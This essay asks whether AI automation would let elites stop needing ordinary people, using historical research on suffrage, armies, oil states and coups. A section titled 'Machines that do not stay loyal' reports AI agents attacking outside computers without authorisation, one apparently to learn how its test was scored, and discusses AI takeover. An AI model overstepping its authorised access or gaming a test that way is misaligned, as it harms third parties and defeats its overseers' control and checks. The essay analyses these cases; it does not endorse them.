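Even if the human economy began with enough, faster growth in the automated economy could squeeze it over time. If the two started at the same size, and the automated economy grew by 30 per cent a year while the human one grew by 3 per cent, the automated economy would be 99 times as large after about 20 years. People in the human economy would be producing about 80 per cent more than before, so they would not be poor by their own standards, but the owners of the automated economy would outbid them for anything the owners wanted. They would do better with cheap AI of their own. 80,000 Hours thinks that competition might put equally powerful AI in many hands, which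 would make the excluded less like peasants and more like a second industrial economy.

Another argument is that the owners would need people to sell to. Drago and Laine think the owners could manage without ordinary customers, while Borretti thinks a government could keep money circulating by taxing the AI economy and paying welfare, which people would spend on food and rent.

His comparison resolves the economic puzzle but gives no reason to think people would be safe. Suppose a government raises 30 units in tax, spends 20 on missiles and pays 10 in welfare. If it abolished welfare and spent all 30 on missiles, total spending would be the same. Missile makers would gain, while supermarkets and landlords would lose their customers. Some businesses would therefore lobby to keep welfare, and they could be useful allies for the unemployed during the transition. Their interest in welfare would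 fade as they found other customers or sold their buildings.

### Machines that cannot do the job

All of this assumes machines that can replace workers and soldiers. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the economic historian Aaron Benanav argued that people were blaming machines for a shortage of good jobs that slow economic growth had caused. If machines had been replacing workers quickly, output per worker would have risen quickly, but it didn't. The rise in American productivity that McGeever cites for 1980 to 2025 fits this, at only about 1.4 per cent a year. Benanav was explaining the decades before today's AI, so his argument is limited evidence about what newer systems will do. It does suggest that mass replacement would show up in the productivity figures.

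Soldiers may be harder to replace than office workers. Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), argues that commercial AI succeeds because peaceful business provides plenty of reliable data and fairly clear goals, which war does not. He tests war against eight conditions for successful machine learning drawn up by Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, including many past examples, clear feedback, and a task that doesn't change quickly. He says war meets only one of the eight at all easily, a tolerance for errors, and fails even that one in a hostage rescue or a nuclear crisis. He predicts that war at machine speed will never arrive.

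Lindsay's favourite precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Programmers normally repaired military software in the field, but a missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for repairs, and nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. Anyone who planned to seize a capital with robots would face the same difficulty, because the first real test would be the coup itself, against opponents trying to confuse the machines.

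He also thinks better machines tend to create more work for people. Computers needed programmers, technicians and network engineers, and armies that adopted them became more complicated to run. If military AI follows this pattern, a ruler who dismissed the infantry would have to keep a large staff of specialists happy.

Lindsay listed the need for long chains of reasoning as one of the obstacles, but AI systems have become much better at such reasoning since he wrote. The scarcity of data from real wars has changed less. But his argument is about war between armies, and it may imply that repression at home is easier to automate. Lindsay expects armies to use AI mostly in settings with stable rules and institutions, and a government policing its own cities has maps, identity records, cameras and millions of routine encounters to learn from. It is unclear whether that would be enough to control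 people who were fighting back.

Forecasters disagree widely about when full automation might come. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines artificial general intelligence as a system better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought such a system 80 per cent likely to arrive this century and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said 2047. In late July, the expected date for a first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

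The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as the evidence does. In an older survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every human task by 2047 and the same chance that they would have automated every occupation by 2116. The two questions are similar, but the answers are 69 years apart. The institute's definition also leaves out most physical work, so a system that met it in 2050 could still be unable to repair a pipe or guard a prison.

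A long delay would give people time to prepare. But someone who is 20 today would be 44 in 2050, so even under the slower forecasts, the first premise would come true during many people's working lives.

### Machines that do not stay loyal

AI that could replace everyone might not stay under anyone's control. Borretti thinks the state would lose control soon after the owners did, because human officials sleep, have only a fraction of the information their machines have, and take hours over decisions that the machines could make at once. Countries that left more decisions to the machines would win wars against those that didn't. Officials would end up choosing from lists of options that the machines had written.

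In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that if AI systems outcompete people economically, everything people still own will depend on today's laws and contracts surviving. Shares would then be worth something, and governments could tax AI, only if AI systems had their own reasons to respect the law. *Against the permanent underclass* similarly argues that rushing to get rich before it is too late would not protect people in the futures it describes as likely.

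If these writers are right, an AI takeover would happen instead of the split, leaving the elite no safer than anyone else and nobody else better off. But an elite could still do terrible harm with machines that obeyed only for a time. A coup might need just a few weeks of obedience, and the ruler might lose control only years later, after the majority had already lost its leverage.

The worry about obedience gained real examples in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests, though nobody had authorised them to attack those targets. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model that, in internal tests, did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

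These cases show that the companies with the most expertise could not always keep their own systems within bounds, which is a problem for anyone planning to rely on a robot army. But they don't show that the agents would have turned on the people in charge. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the OpenAI case and concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. An agent that goes too far in pursuit of a task is very different from a soldier who refuses one. Such an agent might obey an order to fire on a crowd and then attack a neighbouring district that the order did not mention.

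Such cases also do not show that people are about to lose control for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from a failure to a permanent loss of human influence needs its own evidence, including evidence that nobody could intervene or recover. In these cases people did intervene and held back a product they had planned to sell.

Fear of losing control of AI could protect the majority for a while. 80,000 Hours suggests that people seeking power may be less willing to use AI to get it if they think the AI might turn on them. This fear would deter careful plotters more than desperate ones, and it would weaken for both as researchers made AI more obedient.

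## Did ordinary people gain rights because rulers needed them?

If researchers make AI reliably obedient, the majority's safety will depend on why rulers share power. The military and economic arguments for the split rest on roughly the same claim, that rulers shared power because they needed ordinary people's labour, taxes and military service, and feared their anger. If so, machines that ended both the need and the fear would also remove the reason for people's rights. The argument is much weaker if rights had other causes, or if people can keep them after the original causes have gone.

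### Votes for soldiers

Harold James claims that governments gave the vote in return for military service, but a government that has won its war could break its promise. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) uses a model to explain why it might keep it. An elite conscripts the poor to fight a foreign enemy. Officers can't always tell whether a conscript is fighting hard, so he will do so only if he expects to benefit from victory. The elite can promise him a share of its income or the vote, which is harder to take back. It keeps its word because another war may come soon, and conscripts it had cheated would not fight hard again.

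The elite's choice depends on how dangerous the enemy is. If defeat would do little harm, the elite offers nothing and accepts that it may lose. If defeat would be ruinous, a promise of welfare payments is enough, since everyone knows that the elite will keep needing soldiers and can't risk cheating them. When the danger is in between, conscripts won't trust a promise of money, and the elite may have to give them the vote.

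Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia and Britain developed differently. Prussia had no natural borders, and after Napoleon defeated it in 1806 its rulers abolished serfdom and conscripted its men. Germany, which Prussia dominated, introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889. All German men could vote in national elections from 1871, but an upper chamber that Prussia controlled held most of the power, and Prussia's own voting system favoured the rich. Britain, an island, was in less danger. It mobilised 6.2 million men in the First World War, about 13 per cent of its population, and in 1918 Parliament increased the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million.

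In this model, an elite with robot soldiers would not offer its people votes or pensions, no matter how dangerous its enemies were, because robots fight hard without such rewards. But Ticchi and Vindigni chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases can't show how often rulers offered people these rewards to get them to fight hard.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with records from countries around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. It covered 1,371 country-years (one country in one year) in which some men still lacked the vote. Governments extended the vote to more of these men 47 times. In a country without conscription, the chance of an extension in any year was about 1.5 per cent, whether or not the country was at war. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. If those chances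 stayed the same throughout a four-year war, a country with conscription would have about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote, and a country without it about 6 per cent.

Ingesson and colleagues also checked whether conscription made governments more likely to give the vote to women alone. It didn't, as one would expect if the vote was a reward for the people who fought. They also found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms, such as making the government answer to parliament. That is a serious limit because a vote can be worth little when the elected chamber has no power, as the German example shows. And 47 events is a small number from which to draw conclusions about two centuries.

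The bargain also doesn't explain universal suffrage in some of the countries on Ticchi and Vindigni's list. They date it to 1915 in Denmark, 1918 in Sweden and 1919 in the Netherlands, all of which stayed neutral in the First World War. Norway had it before the war. In Britain, the 1918 law gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property requirement, and Ingesson and colleagues attribute this mainly to women's work for the war effort. But many of the women who made shells were under 30 and still could not vote.

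Governments could also get men to fight by offering smaller concessions than rights. Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue, in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), that elites who needed mass armies provided public services, took less for themselves and tried to give the population a common national identity. Men taught at school to love their country may fight for it without asking for the vote. So rulers who depend on people don't always give them rights in return.

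### Guns came centuries before the vote

Noah Smith traces the power of ordinary people to the gun, which began to replace the mounted nobleman in the 1400s. Most European men did not get the vote until more than four hundred years later. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix 2023) reports that before 1848 only a few American states and Swiss cantons let all men vote in reasonably competitive elections. About a fifth of independent countries did so by 1914, and 42 per cent after the First World War.

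The delay makes more sense if what mattered was the size of armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table shows the averages for years when these countries were at war.

| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
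| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

For three centuries armies grew only about as fast as populations. Onorato and colleagues think food was the main limit on their size. An army that lived off the land it marched through would starve if it became too big or stayed too long in one place. Railways removed this limit. After 1859, when France first made serious use of them in a war, the great powers' wartime forces were larger by about two million on average. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. The French Revolution, which many historians treat as the start of the mass army, made no clear difference to army size across the thirteen countries studied.

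Before the railways, rulers could fight wars using soldiers to whom they owed very little. Recruiters looked for men too poor to refuse, and officers punished deserters savagely. Many soldiers were foreigners, including about half of the Dutch army and, in several important battles late in the Thirty Years War, more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command. In 1793 France did conscript men without exempting the rich, and it adopted a constitution that promised universal suffrage, but the constitution never took effect and Napoleon later let wealthy men pay for replacements. Ticchi and Vindigni cite the argument that early modern wars destroyed parliaments in continental Europe, and in those centuries guns probably helped kings more than farmers.

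Smith could reply that the gun was necessary but not sufficient, and that its political effect came only with railways, taxes and organisation. This defence is reasonable and fits his later view that societies take a long time to reorganise around a weapon. But it means a cheap weapon doesn't empower ordinary people unless their rulers also need them in very large numbers. By the same reasoning, cheap drones might not empower insurgents either.

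The decline of mass armies provides a rough test of what happens when rulers need fewer soldiers. Onorato and colleagues found that wartime forces shrank after about 1970, when missiles and other precise weapons allowed armies to strike from a distance, though there have been few great-power wars since then to measure. By Boix's count, democracy spread from between 30 and 40 per cent of countries in the mid-twentieth century to about 60 per cent in the early 2000s, whereas it should have declined if it depended on mass armies. This is reassuring about smaller armies, but governments in those decades still needed people to work, pay taxes and serve as police.

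A simpler version of Smith's argument would predict more democracy where citizens own more guns. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and survive, reports little correlation between gun ownership and democracy. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Defenders of the theory answer that armed citizens don't have to be able to win; they only have to make repression harder. That could be true, but it is hard to see in the data, because a government that feared its citizens' guns might take them away.

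### Fear of revolution

Rulers may have granted rights because they feared the people, whether or not they needed them. In *Conquered or Granted* (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski uses worldwide records dating back to the first representative institutions and concludes that governments extended the vote to poorer classes in response to the threat of revolution. Women, by contrast, seem in his findings to have gained the vote because politicians expected to win elections with their support.

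The threat of revolution is hard to measure from riots at home, because a slump might cause both the riots and the reform, and a government that concedes early may prevent the riots. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tried to avoid these problems by looking at revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. For example, news of an uprising in Germany might well frighten a Danish government that did nothing to cause it. Using two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, they found that the right to vote spread as the theory predicts. They also found some evidence that wars led to reform.

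Fear of revolution could explain the neutral countries better than a bargain with soldiers can. Sweden and the Netherlands granted universal suffrage just after revolutions in Russia and Germany, when their own rulers had good reason to fear the same. Denmark is harder to explain this way, because its reform came two years before the Russian Revolution.

News of a revolution can persuade people as well as frighten them. When Paris rose in 1848, liberals elsewhere heard that votes for all men were possible, and some politicians may have changed their minds for that reason. Aidt and Jensen's method can't easily separate fear from persuasion. Economists still dispute whether the English farm riots of 1830 and 1831 helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by researchers who have studied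 several such episodes, calls the threat "one of the causal drivers", which seems about as much as the evidence supports.

If rulers granted rights because they feared soldiers returning from war, conscription should have led to broad democratic reform soon after wars ended. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign of this. Their result supports the idea that rulers bargained with soldiers more than the idea that they feared them, but it is little evidence of whether rulers feared workers or a crowd in the capital.

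Von Knebel goes further and thinks it unlikely that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy. He relies mostly on the weak link between democracy and gun ownership, which is poor evidence about revolution because strikers and crowds have often threatened governments without many guns. He also concentrates on reforms that rulers led themselves, which leaves out many of the cases in which fear was most obvious. Even so, one of his cases is the 1832 reform, and he quotes the prime minister behind it, Earl Grey, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The studies by Przeworski and by Aidt and Jensen are better evidence, and they suggest that fear mattered a good deal.

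The disagreement affects which machines would be dangerous. If governments gave people the vote in return for fighting foreign enemies, an army of robots at the border would be enough to end the bargain. If they gave it because they feared revolt, people would keep their leverage until machines could put one down, which may be much harder.

### Elites who wanted reform

Some of the rich may have wanted more people to vote. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that when there are few voters, politicians win by handing out favours to just over half of them. As more people vote, each favour becomes too small to matter, and politicians do better by offering something everyone can use, such as clean water.

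Suppose a town has 100 voters and £1,000 to spend. A politician can give 51 of them about £20 each, or build a sewer that is worth £15 to every resident. The 51 prefer the cash, so the politician who offers it wins, and the other 49 get nothing. If the town gives 900 more people the vote, a winning majority is 501, and the same money comes to only about £2 each. The politician who offers the sewer now wins. The original 100 voters each get a benefit worth £15, compared with an average of £10 before, so they gain on average from extending the vote even though nobody threatened them.

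The example fits nineteenth-century Britain fairly well. Boix reports that death rates in British industrial towns rose after 1800 and life expectancy did not recover until the 1870s. Rich townspeople could catch cholera too, so they had a reason to want sewers for everyone. The same reasoning offers little reassurance about the split, because an elite with its own water supply, doctors and guarded suburbs would gain much less from public services and might see no point in sharing power to get them.

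### Workers who were hard to replace

Early factory owners depended heavily on their workers but still opposed giving them the vote. Boix attributes this opposition to the kind of labour they used. The first factories broke skilled work into simple tasks that almost anyone could learn, so owners could easily replace workers who caused trouble. Workers' share of British national income fell from about 60 per cent around 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845. Because the gap between rich and poor was so wide, the rich expected voters to demand a great deal from them.

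In the twentieth century, electric machinery and assembly lines required workers who could read instructions and make repairs, and large companies needed more office staff. White-collar employees made up about 15 per cent of American manufacturing workers in 1920 and about 30 per cent in 1970. Wages rose, incomes became more equal, and the rich had less to fear from elections. Boix thinks this allowed capitalism and universal suffrage to coexist.

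If Boix is right, people had power when they were hard to replace, and being useful alone gave them little. Slaves are the extreme example, since plantations could not run without them and they still had little power. AI might therefore weaken workers long before it made them unnecessary, if it let employers hire almost anyone for jobs that once took years to learn. However, many of these economic changes came in the same decades as the world wars and the Russian Revolution, which makes their effects hard to separate in his history.

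### The spread of an idea

Ticchi and Vindigni argue that democracy is weak in Latin America and Africa because these regions mostly escaped mass warfare. But Boix notes that Latin American countries moved to democracy in the 1980s, following several in southern Europe, and that more countries did so when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Hardly any of these countries had just fought a mass war. Some rulers blundered, as Augusto Pinochet did in 1988 when he held a referendum on his own rule in Chile and lost. Others faced foreign pressure, or wanted to join a European Community that admitted only democracies.

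India may be the strongest case for the power of ideas. After independence it gave the vote to all adults, most of them poor and unable to read, although it had no conscription. Its new leaders could probably have kept a narrower franchise, but they had promised democracy and many of them believed in it. The people also had some leverage, because the independence movement had relied on millions of Indians refusing to cooperate with British rule.

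Belief in equal rights existed long before most people had them, so the belief alone probably wasn't enough to secure them. Once a few powerful countries were democratic, though, governments elsewhere found it harder to justify denying people the vote. A future elite that no longer needed its population would still have grown up believing in equal rights, and so would its allies and children. That would give people some protection, but it is hard to say for how long.

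### Governments that live on oil

Oil gives a government an income that doesn't depend on its people's work, so oil states are the closest historical test of the intelligence curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that exported more oil tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences, and the pattern was not confined to the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on their security forces, and their countries can grow rich without the education and specialised jobs that often come before democracy.

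Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely on oil and minerals. Some of their results even suggested that countries became more democratic. They objected that Ross and others mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a great deal of oil and no national elections, but it was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so its lack of elections may have an older cause. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over a much longer time, often from before it produced any oil.

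Haber and Menaldo's method could miss cases where oil prevented democracy. If a monarchy finds oil and stays a monarchy, its record shows no change, though it might have become a democracy without the oil. They tried to allow for this by comparing producers with neighbours that had few resources, but the producers might not have developed as those neighbours did, even without the oil.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the years studied. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely only after the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until that decade, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to receive the money themselves. A study that averages the two periods can miss an effect that exists only in the later one.

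This matters for AI because private companies currently receive most of the income from it. A government that taxed those companies would have revenue that didn't come from workers, but it would depend on the companies' owners instead. If the state owned the AI systems and kept the profits, as oil states did with oil after the 1970s, its ruler would depend less on everyone else. Public ownership might still be a good way to share the gains, but only while voters controlled the government that received them.

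Von Knebel adds that oil, like land, cannot leave the country, so people whose wealth comes from it cannot escape high taxes and have more reason to oppose elections. He notes that researchers disagree about whether data and computing power resemble oil in this respect.

### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway had universal and equal suffrage by 1914. When companies found large amounts of oil in its waters in 1969, it also had strong parties, courts and a civil service, and voters who expected to control public money. Its governments saved much of the oil income in a public fund and did not become autocratic. This suggests that people who already have rights can keep them when a government finds another source of money.

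But Norway's government has continued to need its people. Oil provides about 30 per cent of its revenue by Drago and Laine's figures, and most of the rest comes from Norwegians who work, spend and run businesses. Norway is therefore good evidence about partial automation but much weaker evidence about an economy with no workers.

The Gulf monarchies show that rulers can look after people whose taxes they hardly need. Their citizens pay little or no income tax, and many receive free health care, free education and secure government jobs, but they cannot vote their rulers out. Some writers expect AI to lead to a similar comfortable dependence. Von Knebel suggests that future autocracies of this kind might be especially stable, because they would have popular support as well as money.

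This generosity probably comes partly from fear of unrest. In 2011, when protests were bringing down governments elsewhere in the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on pay, jobs and housing. In the same weeks he sent troops to Bahrain to support its monarchy against protesters. He apparently still thought his own subjects dangerous enough to be worth paying, but a ruler guarded by machines might not see his subjects that way.

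In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreign workers make up close to nine-tenths of the population and do most of the private sector's work. The economy would stop without them, yet they have almost no political rights, because governments can deport anyone who protests and recruit someone else. Citizens receive far more, although the state needs them less. Gulf rulers seem to decide whom to look after by nationality, family ties and fear of unrest at least as much as by usefulness. People who lost their jobs to machines might therefore keep an income as long as their rulers saw them as fellow citizens.

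Kuwait shows how a group can lose its influence when a ruler stops needing its money. Before oil, the ruling family relied on taxes and loans from merchants, who expected a say in return. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how the family later used oil money to make the merchants rich, and how the merchants largely withdrew from politics in exchange. The bargain was voluntary and probably seemed attractive. Kuwaitis did gain an elected parliament in the 1960s, when the state already relied on oil revenue, but emirs suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024.

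### Whether rights outlive the need for people

A right won in return for military service can last long after the service ends. Its origin may matter less than what keeps it in place now. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer called up. Ingesson and colleagues found no link anywhere between conscription and the survival of democracy. Voters can use the vote to defend it, and they also form parties, newspapers and courts whose members would lose their positions in a dictatorship.

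The evidence on oil supports a similar conclusion. Ross reviewed the research again in 2015, in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, and concluded that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. This is a weaker claim than saying that oil destroys established democracies, though von Knebel cites work suggesting that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to fail. If income from AI has the same effect, it would be most dangerous to people who don't yet have political rights.

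Democracies do fail, however, even while their governments still need workers and soldiers. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study finding that only about a fifth of democracies recover once such a decline has begun. In the same study, economic growth made a decline less likely to start but gave no protection after that, so a boom driven by AI might not rescue a democracy already in trouble.

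Von Knebel treats the survival of democracy as a separate question from its origin, and argues that democracies have lasted partly because they outperformed their rivals. One study he cites found that countries became about 20 per cent richer per person after democratising, and democracies have also tended to win their wars. Dictators have struggled to get honest information and to process it centrally, as Soviet planners did. He thinks this advantage in handling information is the one AI is most likely to take from democracies. If it did, a country could deny its people rights without falling behind.

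He ranks the automation of work and rising inequality as the greatest threats to democracy, ahead of automated armies and cheaper repression. Automation and inequality would give the rich more to lose from redistribution and less to gain from an educated, willing population. He judges this from other people's research and doesn't measure the threats against one another. He may well be right about which comes first, since AI is already affecting some office jobs and soldiers still do most of the fighting. But losing their wages would not by itself take away people's votes, so ranking the two threats understates how dangerous they are together.

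### Evidence that would settle the question

The causes are hard to separate in the historical studies because several were present at once. Between 1914 and 1920, European governments fought with mass armies, saw a revolution in Russia, and relied on increasingly skilled workers. A better test would be a country where the government stopped depending on its people in only one way, for reasons unrelated to its politics.

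Oil discoveries come fairly close to a natural experiment, since finding oil doesn't depend on a country being democratic. Guyana already held competitive elections when ExxonMobil found a very large field off its coast in 2015. If its governments come to rely on oil and then become harder to remove, while governments in similar countries without oil do not, the case for the intelligence curse will be stronger. One small country can't settle the question, but researchers could study it together with other democracies that found oil after the 1970s.

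Military automation may provide another test in countries where machines take over much of the fighting while people still do most of the work. If rulers granted the vote mainly in return for military service, governments there should become less willing to make concessions to ordinary citizens, even if they use the machines only in war. If Boix is right about workers, little should change until employers can replace skilled staff. If fear of revolt was decisive, rights should weaken only where governments can also use the machines against crowds. And if people in power mostly act on their beliefs, rights should survive all these changes, at least until a generation grows up without those beliefs.

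## How far do rulers depend on soldiers and police who can refuse?

Fear of revolt restrained past rulers partly because they couldn't be sure their own forces would put one down. Police and secret services can handle everyday discontent, but they rarely have the people, equipment or training to stop tens of thousands of protesters. For that a ruler needs the army, which is also strong enough to remove him. The military argument for the split assumes that this dependence protects ordinary people and that machines would end it.

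### Why rulers fear their own armies

In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik points out that the weapons and privileges soldiers need to crush the opposition also help them act against the ruler. He quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Emperors paid their guards for their support, and Svolik thinks the businesses that the Egyptian and Syrian armies run may be the modern equivalent.

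How much soldiers can demand depends on how badly the ruler needs them. Tunisia's first two presidents relied on the police and kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. The army was too weak to threaten them, but also of little use in a crisis. In Cuba in the 1930s, governments couldn't keep order without the army. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget in 1936 and vetoed a bill giving the army a larger role in rural schools, the army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him. Congress impeached him because it feared a coup.

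Armies are most likely to intervene in politics when rulers have a moderate need for them, according to the theory and data in Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013). Each side then has a reason to test the other, and one of them may go too far. An army can't make demands if nobody needs it, and a ruler who can't do without his army grants all its demands. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, won a landslide in 1997 and the next year forced out an army chief who wanted the army to have a permanent say in government. In 1999, when Sharif was less popular, he tried to dismiss the next army chief, and the army deposed him.

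Popularity therefore protects a government from its own generals as well as from its voters. A ruler whose forces were all machines would lose this reason to stay popular. He could also have an army as strong as Egypt's that posed as little political threat as Tunisia's. On Svolik's account, no ruler can get both from human soldiers.

Relying on secret police instead doesn't solve the problem. Dragu and Przeworski's *Preventive Repression* (2018) presents a mathematical model of rulers and their security agencies. In the model, the agents who stop opponents from organising can use their position to gain political influence and enrich themselves at the ruler's expense.

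### Dividing the forces

Many rulers protect themselves from coups by creating several security forces that compete with one another, and by recruiting from groups with a stake in the regime. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had at least eight such agencies and forces, with no single authority to coordinate them. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that these measures make rulers worse at dealing with popular unrest. Divided forces from a narrow part of society gather poorer intelligence, so they can't easily pick out organisers before a protest starts, and their members have more to gain from escalating violence. A single force that recruits widely knows more about the population and can rely on surveillance and a few well-chosen arrests, but it is also better placed to overthrow the ruler.

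Chile under military rule fits this argument. Several security services competed there from 1973 until 1977, when the regime put one agency in charge. Violence was high in the early years and then fell. The reorganisation may not fully explain the decline, since by 1977 the regime had already killed, jailed or exiled many of its opponents.

Dividing the armed forces can also fail to protect a ruler. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to his army. In April 2019, while protesters camped outside the army's headquarters, the two forces removed him together, and four years later they went to war with each other.

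Researchers disagree about whether measures against coups keep soldiers loyal during an uprising. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect where the ruler had used a broad set of these measures. Dworschak (2020) found that defection was less likely where rulers gave different forces different specialised tasks. Both findings could be right. Rulers who distrust their armies probably take the most precautions, so a broad set of measures may be a sign that the army was already disloyal.

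Greitens also calculated that East Germany had one security officer for every 166 inhabitants, and the Soviet Union one for every 5,830. In a country of 50 million, the East German ratio would require about 300,000 officers and the Soviet one fewer than 9,000. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, conclude that AI greatly reduces the labour that mass surveillance requires. A future ruler might therefore match East Germany's level of surveillance with a staff closer in size to the Soviet one, and so have far fewer officers to keep loyal.

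A ruler whose machines were sure to obey could also unite his forces without fearing that they would turn on him. If Greitens is right about why divided forces are so violent, a united machine force might kill fewer people than most dictatorships have. But the ruler's opponents would be no freer, because the force would find them earlier.

### How often refusal decides an uprising

The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to remove a regime, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. A campaign counted as a success if it had a visible effect and achieved its stated aim within two years of ending. By this measure, 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

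They counted a defection only when a regime's security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, not when individuals deserted routinely. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. Nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded therefore did so without one. In those cases, officials or business leaders may have withdrawn their support, or the ruler may have decided not to order an attack. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched past thousands of armed police and soldiers, who received no order to stop them.

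Stephan and Chenoweth report that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times likelier to succeed. The figure compares the ratio of successes to failures in campaigns with and without defections, and a rough reconstruction shows how it can be so large. Out of every 100 nonviolent campaigns, about 28 succeeded with defections and 25 without, leaving 47 that did not fully succeed. If defections occurred in only one of those 47, campaigns with defections had 28 successes for one failure, and the rest had 25 successes for 46 failures. The first ratio is about 52 times the second, but only about 25 times if defections occurred in two of the 47. The reconstruction counts partial successes as failures and leaves out the study's other variables, but it shows that the exact figure depends on a few cases. For violent campaigns, defections made no statistically clear difference.

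The data also don't show that defections caused the successes. Some soldiers may desert a ruler only because he is already falling, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data don't record the order of events well enough to settle this. They also warn that the data may leave out movements that were crushed at the start, which would make protest look more effective than it is.

Defection also takes several forms. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides were more likely in violent campaigns. Unarmed crowds therefore seem to succeed mostly when soldiers do nothing, and rarely need soldiers to fight for them.

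Some of the wider research is now in dispute. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) expanded the article into a book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which estimated that defections raised the probability of success by 60 per cent, according to a review by E-International Relations. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026, so the figure needs checking against them. The same month, Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, wrote that the book had misreported some results and that others changed under small and reasonable adjustments to the statistics. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that peaceful campaigns do much better than violent ones. Their criticism is mainly about which kind of campaign works better, and does not settle how much refusal matters to either.

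Protest has also become less successful. In Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth says that about half of nonviolent campaigns succeeded over the century the book covers, but only 33 per cent did in the latest eight years of preliminary data, which ran to 2017. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports a similar success rate for nonviolent campaigns since 2010, and only 8 per cent for violent ones. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 per cent of cases since 2010. The lab's figure and the 33 per cent figure probably cover different sets of campaigns.

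Smaller crowds are part of the explanation, according to Peace Magazine. Rulers have also become better at preventing refusal, and they can do so without robots. Peace Science Digest lists some of their methods, such as paying off the inner circle and brutally punishing accused defectors in public.

### Uprisings in which soldiers stood aside

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Tens of thousands of people gathered around the Russian parliament to protect Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. The plotters had enough weapons to storm the building and planned to use elite units, including the KGB's Alpha Group, but the officers were unwilling to cause a massacre, and the coup collapsed within three days.

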